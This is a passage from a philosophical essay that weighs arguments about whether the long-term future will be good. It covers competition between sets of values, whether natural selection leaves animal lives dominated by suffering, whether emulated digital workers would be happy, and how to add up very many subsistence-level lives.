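Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a group's share of the population, *f*<sub>i</sub> is the rate at which its values spread, and *f̄* is the average rate. A group grows as long as its values spread faster than average. Suppose 1% of people are patient and share Christiano's values, and everyone else cares only about the near term. If the patient group's values spread 50% faster each year, it reaches about 10% of the population within five years and 60% within ten. With a 10% advantage, the group still wins in the end, but more slowly. Crawford says it would then reach 5% within seven years, but by his equation it would take between sixteen and seventeen.

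He then adds fanatics, such as Nazis, Maoists or religious extremists, who also care strongly about the future. They start at 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the patient and well-meaning group and 1 for everyone else. The well-meaning group grows to just over 20% and then shrinks, while the fanatics keep growing. If fanatics take over completely, the share of value that survives could be zero or negative, even though selection has favoured patience as Christiano predicted.

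Crawford made up these rates, and he admits that no fanatical movement is likely to spread faster than its rivals forever. He also gives an example that supports Christiano. Ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and drop to 0.8 in between, while the well-meaning group starts at 5% and stays at 1.5. Although one fanatical group is always spreading faster, the well-meaning group can outgrow them all because its average rate is higher. The outcome therefore depends on average rates over a long period, and nobody knows what those would be. Fanatical movements have often grown quickly when people were frightened and wanted a strong group to belong to. People who think impartially about doing good may be better at cooperating and at reaching their goals, but they are less willing to seize power or silence opponents.

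Crawford disputes the first premise by arguing that caring about the future makes people cautious. Someone who knows how much is at stake, and how little anyone can predict, will hesitate before doing anything drastic or irreversible. A person who cares only about the next few years may reshape institutions for private advantage and unintentionally change the distant future. He disputes the third premise by arguing that well-meaning people might fail to give advanced AI their values, or might succeed and later find that they had chosen the wrong ones.

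He concludes that we have no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good. This is a fair criticism of Christiano's confidence, since Christiano called the influence of those who are patient one of the most solid features of an uncertain future. But it does not give us a lower estimate to replace 10%. Much of Christiano's argument against inevitable selfishness also still holds, because the fanatics in Crawford's model win by caring about the future too.

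### Whether concern about suffering can wait

Shulman's strategy works for goals that agents can postpone, but Buhler (2023) argues in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering* that preventing suffering cannot be postponed. He compares two groups that compete for the same territory. Both value things like pleasure, but only the humane group also counts suffering as bad. Suppose that expanding without precautions would cause *x* units of suffering for every 10 units of value. The humane group then faces what he calls a disvalue penalty of *x*/10, while the other group's penalty is zero because it does not count suffering. Only the humane group therefore has a reason to slow down and take precautions, or even to stay at home.

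Buhler argues that if the humane group expanded now and dealt with suffering later, like Shulman's Eudaimonians, much of the suffering would happen during the expansion. Software that runs the expansion might suffer. A war with another civilization might cause terrible suffering, and preparing to avoid one has to begin before the two sides meet. The humane group also has more to fear from a corrupted goal, because a small error in a plan to create happy minds could produce miserable ones. People who care most about suffering today also tend to doubt that settling space is a good idea, so selection against that doubt may also remove concern for suffering.

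Buhler expects some members of the humane group to try joining its rivals and persuading them to be careful, but he thinks anyone who slowed the project down would gradually be pushed out, until the only humane members left were those who did not press their case. Another objection is that, by the same reasoning, competition would eliminate every value except expansion. Buhler accepts that some such pressure exists but thinks it is much weaker against a wish to create happiness, because people can act on that wish later. Shulman could therefore be right about happiness even if Buhler is right about suffering.

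Readers questioned how large the effect would be. One pointed out that religious people spend a lot of effort on things that do not help them survive, yet seem to have more children than other people. Buhler replied that rich countries today are in an unusual period when people can survive with almost any values, and that this probably won't last. Another reader cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that long-term growth of knowledge requires tolerance and openness to criticism. A society that corrects its errors might then make moral progress too, and either care about suffering or have a good reason not to. Buhler himself is deeply uncertain how strong the selection would be. His argument establishes which way values would shift, other things being equal, but not how fast.

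Concern about suffering may not be the only handicap. Carlsmith also lists refusing to lie or steal, protecting frail biological humans, and taking time to reflect. He admits that it is a little too easy to find a rival with an advantage when he can choose from all possible value systems. The rival would also have to come into existence and become powerful. Full Locusts may never do so, but a civilization that simply thinks less about suffering could arise without any strange new desire.

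The effect on the estimate depends on *x*. Suppose agents who value happiness but ignore suffering win the Eudaimonians' half of the universe, and the Locusts' half produces nothing good or bad. If a unit of suffering cancels a unit of value and *x* is 2, the surviving share is 40% instead of 50%. The share falls to zero when *x* is 10 and to minus 10% when *x* is 12, which by this measure is worse than an empty universe. The winners would still consider that outcome very good because they do not count suffering.

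## What natural selection has done to the balance of pleasure and pain

Buhler doubts that the winners of a competition would care about suffering, but how much suffering they would feel is a separate question. The only long record of competition among beings that feel comes from animals. Natural selection shaped their pleasures and pains over hundreds of millions of years, and for nearly all of that time nobody was steering it. If it had clearly made most lives miserable, we would have a reason to expect the same from other unsteered competitions. The case that it did is now much less certain, because the argument that writers on the subject once thought proved it contained a mistake.

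### Why animals feel anything

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues that no set of inherited reflexes could cover every situation a complicated animal meets, so it does better if it can choose. Pleasure and pain then push it towards choices that help it survive and breed. Ng points out that a person with burnt fingers pulls the arm away before feeling any pain, because the spinal cord triggers the movement. The pain comes afterwards and serves to make the person more careful next time.

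This explains why some things feel better than others, but not why anything has to feel bad. An animal that felt slight pleasure while starving and intense pleasure while eating would, in principle, be just as motivated to look for food. Ng argues that feelings take a lot of energy. The human brain makes up 2–3% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy. He assumes that each further unit of feeling takes more energy than the last, so a moderate pleasure combined with a moderate pain takes less than one pleasure of twice the strength. He thinks this is also why we feel neutral most of the time.

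Natural selection does not favour lives that are good on balance. In one of Ng's examples, an animal that survives to breed has a lifetime welfare of 2, and one that dies young has a welfare of −1. If each parent has ten offspring and three survive, the population triples every generation, and the offspring's total welfare is −1. If each parent has five offspring and two survive, the population only doubles, but the total is +1. The faster-growing population would outcompete the other even though its members are worse off on average.

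### Ng's argument that suffering predominates

Ng went on to argue that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature as a whole, a claim he called the Buddhist Premise. In his model every animal either succeeds in breeding or fails. Success brings enjoyment *E*, failure brings suffering *S*, and *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds. Producing these feelings costs the body *C*<sub>E</sub> and *C*<sub>S</sub>. A larger gap between success and failure makes animals try harder, so Ng assumes that selection makes the gap as wide as possible for a given total cost:

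maximize *E*(*C*<sub>E</sub>) + *S*(*C*<sub>S</sub>) for a fixed value of *C*<sub>E</sub> + *n* *C*<sub>S</sub>.

The cost of suffering counts *n* times because *n* animals bear it. Ng also assumes that pleasure and pain are equally hard to produce and that both have diminishing returns, so that the curve relating feeling to cost flattens as the cost rises (mathematicians call such a curve concave). At the best division of the budget, shifting a little cost from one feeling to the other gains nothing. This gives

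*n* *E*′(*C*<sub>E</sub>) = *S*′(*C*<sub>S</sub>),

where *E*′ and *S*′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of cost would produce. If nine animals fail for each success, the last unit spent on one animal's suffering has to yield nine times as much as the last unit spent on enjoyment. With diminishing returns, this can happen only if the body spends less on the pain of each failure than on the pleasure of a success.

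Each failure therefore hurts less than a success pleases, and the difference grows as failure becomes more common. Ng had not expected this result and described it as a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. But he judged from a diagram that each animal's pain would not fall enough to make up for the number of animals in pain. He concluded that total suffering, *nS*, exceeds total enjoyment, *E*.

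### The mistake and the repaired model

This result spread widely. According to Groff (2019), in *How much do wild animals suffer*, many academic and popular works cite Ng's paper for the claim that suffering predominates, and often cite several other sources that all rely on it too. Ng and Zach Groff then found that the diagram had misled him. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, substitute *n* = *S*′/*E*′ into the claim that *nS* is greater than *E*, which turns it into

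*S*(*C*<sub>S</sub>) *S*′(*C*<sub>S</sub>) > *E*(*C*<sub>E</sub>) *E*′(*C*<sub>E</sub>).

Each side is half the slope of the squared curve, so suffering is sure to exceed enjoyment if the squared curve, like the original, flattens as the cost rises. Diminishing returns in the original curve don't guarantee that its square flattens, and Groff and Ng know of no biological evidence that would settle whether it does.

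Whether enjoyment or suffering is greater can depend on the exact curve relating feeling to its cost. Suppose nine animals die young for each one that breeds, and feeling rises with the square root of its cost. The best division puts 81 units into the survivor's pleasure and 1 unit into the pain of each animal that dies. The survivor's enjoyment is then 9, which equals the total suffering of the other nine. If feeling instead rises with cost to the power of three quarters, the survivor's enjoyment is 81 times the total suffering. If the power is one third, total suffering is three times the enjoyment. All three curves have the diminishing returns that Ng required.

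Groff and Ng think a logarithmic curve may be the most plausible, based on evidence they call suggestive. People can tell a 10-centimetre line from an 11-centimetre one, but a line must be about 110 centimetres long before they can tell it from a 100-centimetre one. Reported life satisfaction also rises roughly with the logarithm of income. Even a logarithmic curve doesn't settle whether enjoyment or suffering is greater. If nine animals still fail for each success, and a feeling that uses *C* units of resources has strength ln(*C* + 1), then with an average of 1 unit per animal, the survivor's enjoyment is 2.30 and total suffering is 0.95. With an average of 5 units, enjoyment rises only to 3.40, while suffering rises to 10.84.

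One possible reading is that creatures with more intense feelings have a worse balance of suffering to enjoyment. Groff and Ng suggest this but caution that a larger nervous system may also need more resources to produce the same feeling. The main result is that the theory does not settle whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. Groff stresses that the correction does not show that enjoyment does.

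### Animals that die young

Many people who think that nature contains more suffering than happiness never relied on the model and argue instead from the number of young that animals produce. Ng's table of offspring lists 6,000 to 20,000 eggs per brood for a bullfrog and about two million per spawning for a common scallop. If the population is stable, each mother leaves on average only one daughter that lives to breed, and nearly all the rest die early. The philosopher Horta (2010) argues in *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* that animals' suffering vastly outweighs their happiness because most of them starve or are eaten alive soon after they come into existence. His later paper, *The Problem of Evil in Nature* (2015), presents this as an unavoidable consequence of evolution where resources are scarce.

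The numbers are hard to dispute, but how much suffering they imply is less clear. Ng defines happiness as the intensity of feeling added up over time, and a short life leaves little time for pain. Suppose one hatchling in a thousand lives for five years and the others each suffer for ten minutes before dying. Their suffering totals about a week, so the survivor could outweigh it with contentment only one 260th as intense as their agony. If the others starve over three days instead, their suffering totals more than eight years, and the survivor's contentment would have to be more intense than their agony to balance it. The manner of death therefore matters about as much as the number of deaths.

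Groff and Ng add that each early death may hurt less where early death is common, as their model implies. They see some support for this in the very short lives that animals with huge broods often have, but this evidence is weak, because a short life doesn't show that pain is weak. Lukas Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, thinks the idea works for some species and fails for others. An adult mayfly lives for a day or two and spends it mating, so it would gain little from pain that made it protect a leg. A sea turtle may have hundreds of young, most of which die, but one that survives can live for fifty to eighty years and needs its limbs throughout. Every turtle that breeds has benefited from pain that taught it to avoid injury, and selection cannot remove that pain from only the hatchlings that birds will eat.

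Another reply is that many of the animals that die may feel nothing. Some die as eggs, before they have a working nervous system. Ng argues that only animals with flexible behaviour can be conscious, and considers it debatable whether invertebrates and the simpler vertebrates qualify. He is more confident about birds and mammals, but these have far fewer young. A starling lays four to six eggs in a clutch, so the argument from numbers is much weaker for starlings than for scallops. Horta's conclusion depends heavily on whether newly hatched fish, frogs and insects can suffer.

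Animals may also feel pleasure that nobody has looked for. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, cites a review by Webb and colleagues which found that animal welfare science has focused on negative experiences and neglected positive ones. Evidence of happiness in animals is scarce partly because of what researchers chose to study, so the scarcity isn't evidence for or against such happiness.

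### Moods, false alarms and lasting pain

Ng's model treats feeling as a reward for success and a penalty for failure, but animals spend much of the day in moods such as calm, hunger and fear. Groff and Ng accept that their model would be less informative if emotions mainly regulate mood or help an animal concentrate on threats and opportunities. How often an animal meets those situations would then matter more than how often it fails to breed.

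Moods adjust to circumstances. Animals and people respond less to a stimulus that keeps recurring, probably because an animal that stayed satisfied for good after one meal would starve. Animals in harsh places may adjust in the same way and come to feel much as they would in milder ones. Outward hardship would then be a poor guide to how a life feels, for people at subsistence income as well as for animals.

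Some feelings cannot fade without killing the animal. Gloor points out that an animal that got used to hunger would stop looking for food. Fear has to persist where predators are common, even when none is in sight. He also expects moods to lean towards the negative because a body can be wrong in many ways (too hot, too cold, thirsty, exposed) and right in only a few. This last step is doubtful because having more kinds of bad state doesn't mean spending more time in them. An animal could spend most of its day in one of the few good states.

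False alarms are a better reason to expect frequent distress. Suppose that an animal uses 1 unit of energy when it runs from a rustle in the grass, and that staying put when a predator is there does as much harm as losing 100 units. Running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%, so a well-adapted animal may take fright at 99 harmless rustles for every real attack it escapes. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle. The wasted energy slightly reduces the number of young the animal can raise, but the unpleasantness of the frights doesn't affect that number unless it interferes with something else, so selection does little to reduce the unpleasantness.

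Pain might also be more intense than it needs to be. In *When feeling is worth it* (2026), Alonso and Schuck-Paim treat the capacity to feel, and the intensity of feelings, as products of evolutionary trade-offs between benefits and drawbacks. According to a reply in the discussion below their post, once pain is strong enough to do its job, further intensity might persist by chance if it had no drawback. But the reply adds that this probably doesn't happen often, because more intense feeling probably requires more brain capacity, though nobody knows how large that drawback is.

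Pain can also continue when it is of no use. Gloor's examples are internal parasites, which no behaviour can remove, and arthritis in animals that have already bred. He notes that useless pleasure is less common. An animal in constant pain can often still reproduce, whereas one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what keeps it alive. This is a stronger argument for pessimism than the original model because it doesn't depend on the shape of an unknown curve, but it covers only some animals for part of their lives.

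Gloor also reports an argument for optimism, credited to Michael St Jules. Animals learn to avoid what hurts and seek out what feels good, and they get better at finding it, so pleasant events might become more common over a life and painful ones rarer. Another participant in the discussion replied that many painful situations are hard to avoid, however much an animal has learned.

Neither of these 2026 contributions quantifies the average welfare of wild animals. Gloor recommends either staying uncertain or closely studying the lives of representative animals, and he quotes Groff as agreeing that arguments from evolutionary costs deserve relatively little weight. One commenter reports that scientists in the field tend to think welfare depends on the details of each species. Another would like to fit a deer with a small camera and an activity tracker, and guesses that its life would look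 better than we expect. A sceptic, replying to Gloor in the same discussion, doubts that judgement calls about net welfare are any better than theoretical arguments, even when based on close study of wild animals' lives. Observation can show how often a deer eats, hides and limps, but it doesn't settle how to weigh the pain of a broken leg against hours of calm.

The evidence is too weak to show whether natural selection made the average life good or bad. It does show that selection can sustain a great deal of suffering as long as the suffering does not stop its victims from breeding.

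### How copied minds would differ

The pessimistic case rests mainly on mass infant death, which has no obvious counterpart among emulations, because a copy begins as a trained adult. Copies may end in huge numbers, as Hanson's spurs do, but a worker that stops once its task is done hasn't starved or failed. Even if failure were rare, though, suffering could still exceed enjoyment. Suppose Ng's model applied to a population with nine successes for every failure. If the intensity of a feeling rose with the resources used to produce it, raised to the power of three quarters, each failure would hurt so intensely that total suffering would be 81 times total enjoyment. With a power of one third, total enjoyment would be three times total suffering, so the model still doesn't settle which would be greater.

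Ng's argument may not apply to digital minds at all. It concerns the bodily resources that feelings use, and nobody knows whether strong feelings would take more computing power than weak ones. Each animal also has to learn for itself what hurts, while a copied mind starts with everything its original learned. If one worker burnt its hand, a billion later copies could know to be careful without being burnt themselves, though each would remember the pain.

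Natural selection also has to build on whatever is already there. Gloor gives the example of the human spine, which we inherited from ancestors that walked on four legs and which often causes back pain. Engineers could redesign a digital mind in one step, if they understood it well enough. Early emulations and the copied workers would still have the moods and fears of the human brains they came from, even without parasites or arthritis. How long they kept those feelings would depend on what their owners could change and which changes were profitable.

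## Whether the most productive digital workers would enjoy their lives

The owner of a digital mind might be able to set its moods, which no one does for an animal. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers an unregulated economy in which investors own emulations and want the highest return on them. The digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery would make mood easy to adjust, so owners would choose whatever mood got the most work done. Whether the workers enjoyed their lives would depend on which mood that was.

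Bostrom warns against judging digital workers' lives by imagining ourselves in their place. Most of us would hate to work all the time and never see our families again, but that is little evidence of how a mind selected or edited for the job would feel. Pleasant surroundings are also little evidence that a worker is happy, since an emulation could work in a virtual palace on a mountaintop and still be wretched if wretched workers earned more.

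### What present moods suggest

In surveys around the world, most people call themselves quite happy or very happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Surveys of how often people have recently felt good and bad moods give a net score of about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Bostrom mentions these figures as a rough guide to how people feel while working. But people's answers also reflect their evenings and weekends, and emulations would have few of either. An average over all of humanity is also a poor guide to a population copied from only a few hundred people.

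People are moderately happy in most times, places and jobs, so perhaps moderate happiness helps a human-like mind to function. Bostrom finds no compelling reason to rely on this argument, because what helped hunter-gatherers on the savannah may not help modified minds in virtual offices. Cheerfulness may have spread because it showed others that a person was healthy, well liked and confident. If so, people are more cheerful than their work requires, and an owner who cared only about the work might make digital workers less cheerful.

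Hanson expects that owners could make only a limited set of tweaks to emulated minds, so he bases his argument mainly on which people would be copied. He says that productive people are happier, and that employers would favour those who are conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. Most emulations would also have fifty or more years of experience, and he expects older minds to be calmer. He concludes that this world would do well if judged by how many creatures find their lives worth living.

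How far this supports him depends on why productive people are happier. If a steady temperament makes them both happy and productive, their copies will inherit it. If they are happy because good work has brought them money and admiration, the copies may lose the cause of their happiness, since nearly all of them will be poor and surrounded by workers just as good.

The originals' consent is weaker evidence of the copies' well-being than it appears. A commenter in the online reading group *Superintelligence 18*, apparently Hanson, argues that a low-wage economy needs only people willing to create copies that will earn low wages, and that such people may be common. Another participant replies that some egoists would agree to be copied with almost no assurances because they would not identify with the copies or care what happened to them, so their consent would not be evidence of how the copies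 felt.

### Whether fear would get more work done

Bostrom also suggests that happy workers might be more prone to flights of fancy, which few employers want, and that a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might suit most jobs. He compares working at full effort to running up a steep treadmill with no break until death, forty-nine years away. He claims only that nobody knows this bleak picture to be false. He thinks it perfectly possible that joyful eagerness is the best state for most work, in which case the emulation economy could be close to paradise.

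In *The Age of Em*, Hanson argued that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain to motivate people, so pain is probably not very useful for such work. Caplan answered at Econlib (2016) that using pain this way is rare because free workers would quit. Slave labourers under Stalin and Hitler would be killed if they stopped working, so their overseers could hurt them as much as they liked. Caplan added that the scientists who built Stalin's atomic bomb worked hard because they feared execution if it was late.

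The scientists are his best example because their work was far from simple labour. Their case shows that physicists can build a bomb while frightened, but not that fear made them work faster. American physicists had built one four years earlier without such a threat, but the two projects differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison.

In a later post, Caplan (2016) added an argument that applies only to copies. An ordinary slave owner cannot be sure how much a slave can do, but an owner of emulations could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and then punish every later copy that fell short. Caplan concluded that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves, which didn't trouble him because he doubted they would be conscious.

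Peter McCluskey objected in a comment on the post that this works only if tasks stay much the same for a long time. A worker running at a thousand times human speed lives through nearly three years between daily inspections. A human owner would therefore supervise her about as closely as shipowners supervised sailors on the longest voyages a few centuries ago. Other emulations could supervise her, but McCluskey expects them to feel empathy for their staff, as human managers do.

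Caplan's predictions are also in tension, because the humble workaholics he expects employers to copy would need few threats. Hanson adds that when wages are already close to subsistence, an owner gains little by not paying them. Coercion would therefore be most profitable where the work is unpleasant and easy to check, and willing workers are hard to find.

The Foresight Institute's *ITERATE THE GAME*, a chapter of an online book about voluntary cooperation, most confidently denies that misery would make workers more competitive. It predicts that machines will take over manual labour, leaving knowledge work. It argues that if this work needs no cognition, there is nobody to suffer, and if it does, the idea that suffering workers have an advantage over happy ones "contradicts everything we know about knowledge work".

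First-rate knowledge work doesn't require happy workers. Stalin's physicists did it while afraid for their lives. Digital work might also include many short, narrow tasks, such as an hour spent checking figures, where imagination doesn't help and an anxious worker may miss fewer errors. Even if misery gives no advantage, happiness may not give one either. If mood made no difference to output, competition wouldn't select for any particular mood, and emulations would keep the moods of the people they came from.

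Small differences could matter, however, because a worker who earns only enough to pay for her hardware cannot keep running if her income falls by even 1%. Hanson estimates that wages would settle within about four times the cost of hardware, which leaves some room for early emulations to be happier than would maximize profit.

Brian Tomasik's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, published on Reducing Suffering, collects several experiments in which punishment taught better than reward. Rats choosing between two options learned faster from punishment alone than from reward alone, and people sorting items into two categories learned more from negative feedback than from positive. Several researchers explained this by the information in the feedback. With two options, "wrong" also reveals the right answer, whereas "right" may only mean that the guess was lucky. One study with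 four categories, where "wrong" doesn't reveal the right answer, found no difference. If these researchers are right, the advantage comes from being told about mistakes, and an owner could tell a worker about her mistakes without hurting her.

### Whether pleasure costs more than pain

Owners might still prefer misery if it were cheaper to run. Ng's model of animals assumed that pleasure and pain are equally hard for a body to produce, and Carl Shulman makes a similar argument about computers in Reflective Disequilibrium's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). He imagines computing hardware designed for nothing except pleasure, which he calls hedonium, and hardware designed for nothing except pain, which he calls dolorium. If *H* and *D* are the amounts of pleasure and pain that each produces per unit of energy, then

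net pleasure ≈ *H* × (energy spent on hedonium) − *D* × (energy spent on dolorium).

Shulman's default guess is that *H* equals *D*, because pleasure and pain seem to make similar demands on awareness, memory and decision-making. Human experience may mislead us. Sex may be less pleasant than a deadly injury is painful, but this is because an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains by mating once. Designers free of that evolutionary history could make pleasures much stronger. If *H* and *D* are equal, the balance depends on whether agents choose to produce pleasure or pain, and even weak benevolence might make it positive.

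The formula leaves out ordinary workers because Shulman expects hardware built for other tasks to produce far less feeling than hedonium does. Suppose hedonium yields a thousand times as much feeling per unit of energy as a worker. A civilization could then balance the misery of its whole workforce by spending about 0.1% of its energy on hedonium. Someone would still have to want to do this. A commenter on Shulman's post expected competition to leave little hedonium or its painful counterpart, since neither helps its makers reproduce. The commenter added that anyone powerful who cared about pleasure would give rivals a reason to threaten torture. Shulman asked in reply whether such threats would be more common than promises of pleasure.

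The philosopher Knutsson (2017) doubts that the comparison means anything until someone says what a unit of pleasure is. He points out that we could not say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient without a unit for each. He adds that hardware for pain might be easier to create even if it used the same amount of energy. Magnus Vinding raises a different doubt in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*. If people mainly seek relief from needs, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment, and the best possible feeling might then be much weaker than the worst. On that view, contented workers would already feel as good as anyone can, but extreme agony in a small number of workers could outweigh the contentment of many.

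Even if Shulman is right, his argument establishes fairly little about the mood of digital workers. It removes one reason to expect misery, since happy workers would not need more energy simply because they were happy. But it doesn't show whether happy or miserable workers would do the job better.

### Whether a mind could work on pleasure alone

The philosopher David Pearce hopes to end suffering in all sentient beings and to replace it with gradients of bliss. Such a being would still find some things better than others and act accordingly, but its worst moments would feel good. Simple learning programs give this idea some support. If a program lives for exactly *T* steps and receives a reward *r* at each, adding a constant *k* to every reward gives

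(*r*<sub>1</sub> + *k*) + … + (*r*<sub>T</sub> + *k*) = (*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r*<sub>T</sub>) + *kT*.

Every possible plan gains the same *kT*, so the best plan stays the best even if all the rewards are now positive.

This works only if the length of life is fixed. Take a worker who stops running when her task is done. If every hour until then feels like −1, she will hurry. If her owner adds 2 to every hour, each hour feels like +1 and she does best by never finishing. The owner could solve this by adding a final pleasure that starts at 100 and shrinks by 2 for every hour she takes. A task of *h* hours would then bring her a total of *h* + 100 − 2*h*, or 100 − *h*, so she would again want to finish quickly. As long as the task took less than fifty hours, none of her rewards would be negative.

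Real minds are harder to redesign. Tomasik quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert, who imagines a robot that enjoys caring for an injured leg and therefore tries to get injured. A robot that enjoyed escaping injury would look for danger. Shifting the whole scale upwards seems to avoid both problems, but Schubert doubts that the robot's pain has gone if it still shouts for help exactly as before. Tomasik agrees that changing the numbers alone would leave the feeling the same. The arithmetic can therefore show that a worker would keep working without showing that she would enjoy it.

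A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Pain Is the Only School-Teacher* (2020) summarizes another worry, from an essay by the writer Gwern. If burning your hand only took you from 1 to 0 on a scale with no negative values, you might burn it on purpose to enjoy the return to 1. But the burn would still lower your total, so you would do this only if the improvement itself felt good.

People who are usually in a good mood can mostly hold down jobs as well as people who are usually in a low mood, which suggests that a mind can do about the same work with much less suffering. Tomasik thinks suffering could in principle be greatly reduced, though probably not eliminated, but he doubts that our successors would care enough to try. Owners who didn't care might still reduce it for profit. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander calls a boss's control over workers' pleasure centres more abject than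 slavery, but a boss with that control could motivate workers with pleasure alone.

### What would tell the answers apart

Copying would allow unusually good experiments on how mood affects productivity. An employer could make a thousand copies of one worker, raise the mood of half, lower the mood of the rest, and give them all the same jobs. If the happier copies did at least as well in most kinds of work, and kept doing so over long careers, we should expect happy workers. But we should expect misery if the anxious copies did better in the jobs that employed most emulations, especially if workers had no legal right to refuse having their moods altered.

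Workers might also feel nothing. Bostrom suggests that advanced artificial agents may act on an explicit description of their goals, with nothing that corresponds to pleasure or pain. Competition might even remove consciousness, as in his scenario of mindless outsourcers. This answer would be more plausible if engineers could remove the brain's reward system and get the same work at lower cost. But we could not tell from output alone whether the resulting mind still felt anything. We would also need to know which physical processes produce feeling.

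The workers' own reports would be poor evidence, because employers would prefer to copy those who said they were content. Letting workers end their lives would give us better evidence for a while. Hanson expects emulations usually to have a right to suicide, and Bostrom recommends an escape into oblivion in case life becomes worse than death. Many suicides would show that something was wrong, but a low number might only mean that employers had stopped copying the kind of person who would choose to die.

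The copied workers are conscious by assumption, so the remaining doubt is whether they are as content as they say. If they are nearly unedited copies of people who loved their work, the best guess is that they are moderately happy, because copying preserves temperament. The more their owners can edit them, the weaker that guess becomes. Having a trillion workers makes the guess little safer, because they come from only five hundred originals, and misjudging one original's mood means misjudging two billion lives. A profitable edit in one group would also probably spread to the others. If slightly anxious workers made fewer errors, the whole trillion could become unhappy within a few rounds of copying while still saying they liked their jobs.

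## How to value very many lives at subsistence

If each of the trillion copied workers is even a little happy, their total happiness is very large. Whether that makes their world better than a smaller, richer one depends on how good each life is and how we combine the value of the lives. The main error is to assume, before adding anything up, that workers living at subsistence must have lives barely worth living.

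### Income and welfare

A subsistence income covers the cost of staying alive and reproducing and leaves nothing over. A life is barely worth living if the good in it only just outweighs the bad. Subsistence incomes and lives barely worth living often went together in human history, because people who earned just enough to survive were usually hungry and ill, and more money would have bought relief. An emulation's income mostly buys computing time, so a poor emulation need not be hungry or ill. In a passage of *The Age of Em* quoted in Bet On It, Hanson adds that poor emulations would not feel the pain of low status that poor people feel in rich societies, since most emulations would be poor.

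Hanson also defends ordinary subsistence lives. He notes that wages near subsistence applied in effect to almost every animal that ever lived, to almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and to a billion people when he was writing. He thinks poor people, past and present, mostly value their lives, and that anyone who calls such lives not worth living must wish that most of our ancestors had never existed. Caplan replied that no middle-class parent would feel better on hearing that their child would share the fate of nearly every animal. But that parent is comparing a poor life with a comfortable one, and a life can be much worse than a comfortable one and still be well worth living.

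Poverty does matter to the poor. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) cites surveys in which people living in poverty do not share some outsiders' romantic view of life on very little.

Economics connects income with the worth of a life in one way. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to be copied only if the copy would consider her life worth living on the wages she could expect. Lawyers who reason like this keep making copies, and the wage falls to near the lowest that any of them would accept. Suppose the hardware to run a copy costs 10 a day. If the least demanding lawyer would not want to live on less than 12, the wage settles near 12, and her copies find life only just worth living. If she would be glad to live on 6, the wage stops at 10, because no copy can run on less. Her copies then have no money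 to spare, but they are well above the point at which they would rather not exist.

### Ways of adding up lives

Suppose we measure each whole life on a scale where 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, 1 is barely good and 50 is very good. There are 10¹² copied workers, each with a life at 1, which is a deliberately low figure. The alternative is a world of 10¹⁰ people, somewhat more than are alive today, each with a life at 50.

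The total view ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, and the average view ranks them by that sum divided by the number of people. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount *c* from each life before adding:

value = (*w*<sub>1</sub> − *c*) + (*w*<sub>2</sub> − *c*) + … + (*w*<sub>n</sub> − *c*).

A new life then improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*. Other philosophers deny that creating good lives has any positive value. Jan Narveson holds that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. Most who agree with him still think that creating a miserable life makes the world worse.

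| View | Workers at 1 | Smaller world at 50 | Workers at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10¹² | 5 × 10¹¹ | −10¹¹ |
| Average | 1 | 50 | −0.1 |
| Critical level of 2 | −10¹² | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | −2.1 × 10¹² |
| Good lives add nothing, bad lives count | 0 | 0 | −10¹¹ |

The workers' world is twice as good as the smaller world on the total view, but the smaller world is fifty times as good on the average view. With a critical level of 2, the workers' world counts as a great loss, even though every worker is glad to be alive. Someone who thinks good lives add no value has no reason to prefer either world.

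### The Repugnant Conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit showed that the total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better, even though its members had lives barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He had in mind lives that were drab rather than painful, and later described them as containing little but muzak and potatoes.

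Many people reject the total view for this reason, but the conclusion is hard to avoid. If we add the trillion workers at 1 to the ten billion people at 50 without harming anyone, it is difficult to say how the addition makes things worse. If we then change everybody's welfare to 2, the total rises from 1.5 × 10¹² to about 2 × 10¹², the average rises from about 1.5 to 2, and inequality disappears, so this looks like an improvement. If it is, and if the addition did not make things worse, then about a trillion lives at 2 are better than ten billion at 50. Parfit's own argument has the same structure.

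On the average view, adding the workers makes the world worse, because average welfare falls from 50 to about 1.5. But nobody is worse off, and the workers are glad to exist. The view also implies that if everyone's welfare is −50, adding people at −49 makes the world better, because it raises the average.

The critical-level view has a different drawback: it ranks a world of misery above the world of content workers. The trillion content workers total −10¹², while ten billion people in misery, at −50 each, total −5.2 × 10¹¹. The view that good lives add nothing avoids this result, but in its simple form it cannot explain why a future population at 50 would be better than a population of different people at 1.

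Someone who finds the Repugnant Conclusion intolerable may still approve of the world of copied workers, because Parfit's claim is about lives barely worth living and the workers' lives may be better than that. If each worker's welfare were 2.5 instead of 1, their world would be better than the smaller one on the critical-level view. If it were 20, their world would be more than thirty times as good on that view. Only the average view would still rank their world lower until the workers were better off than the ten billion.

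### A total that can change sign

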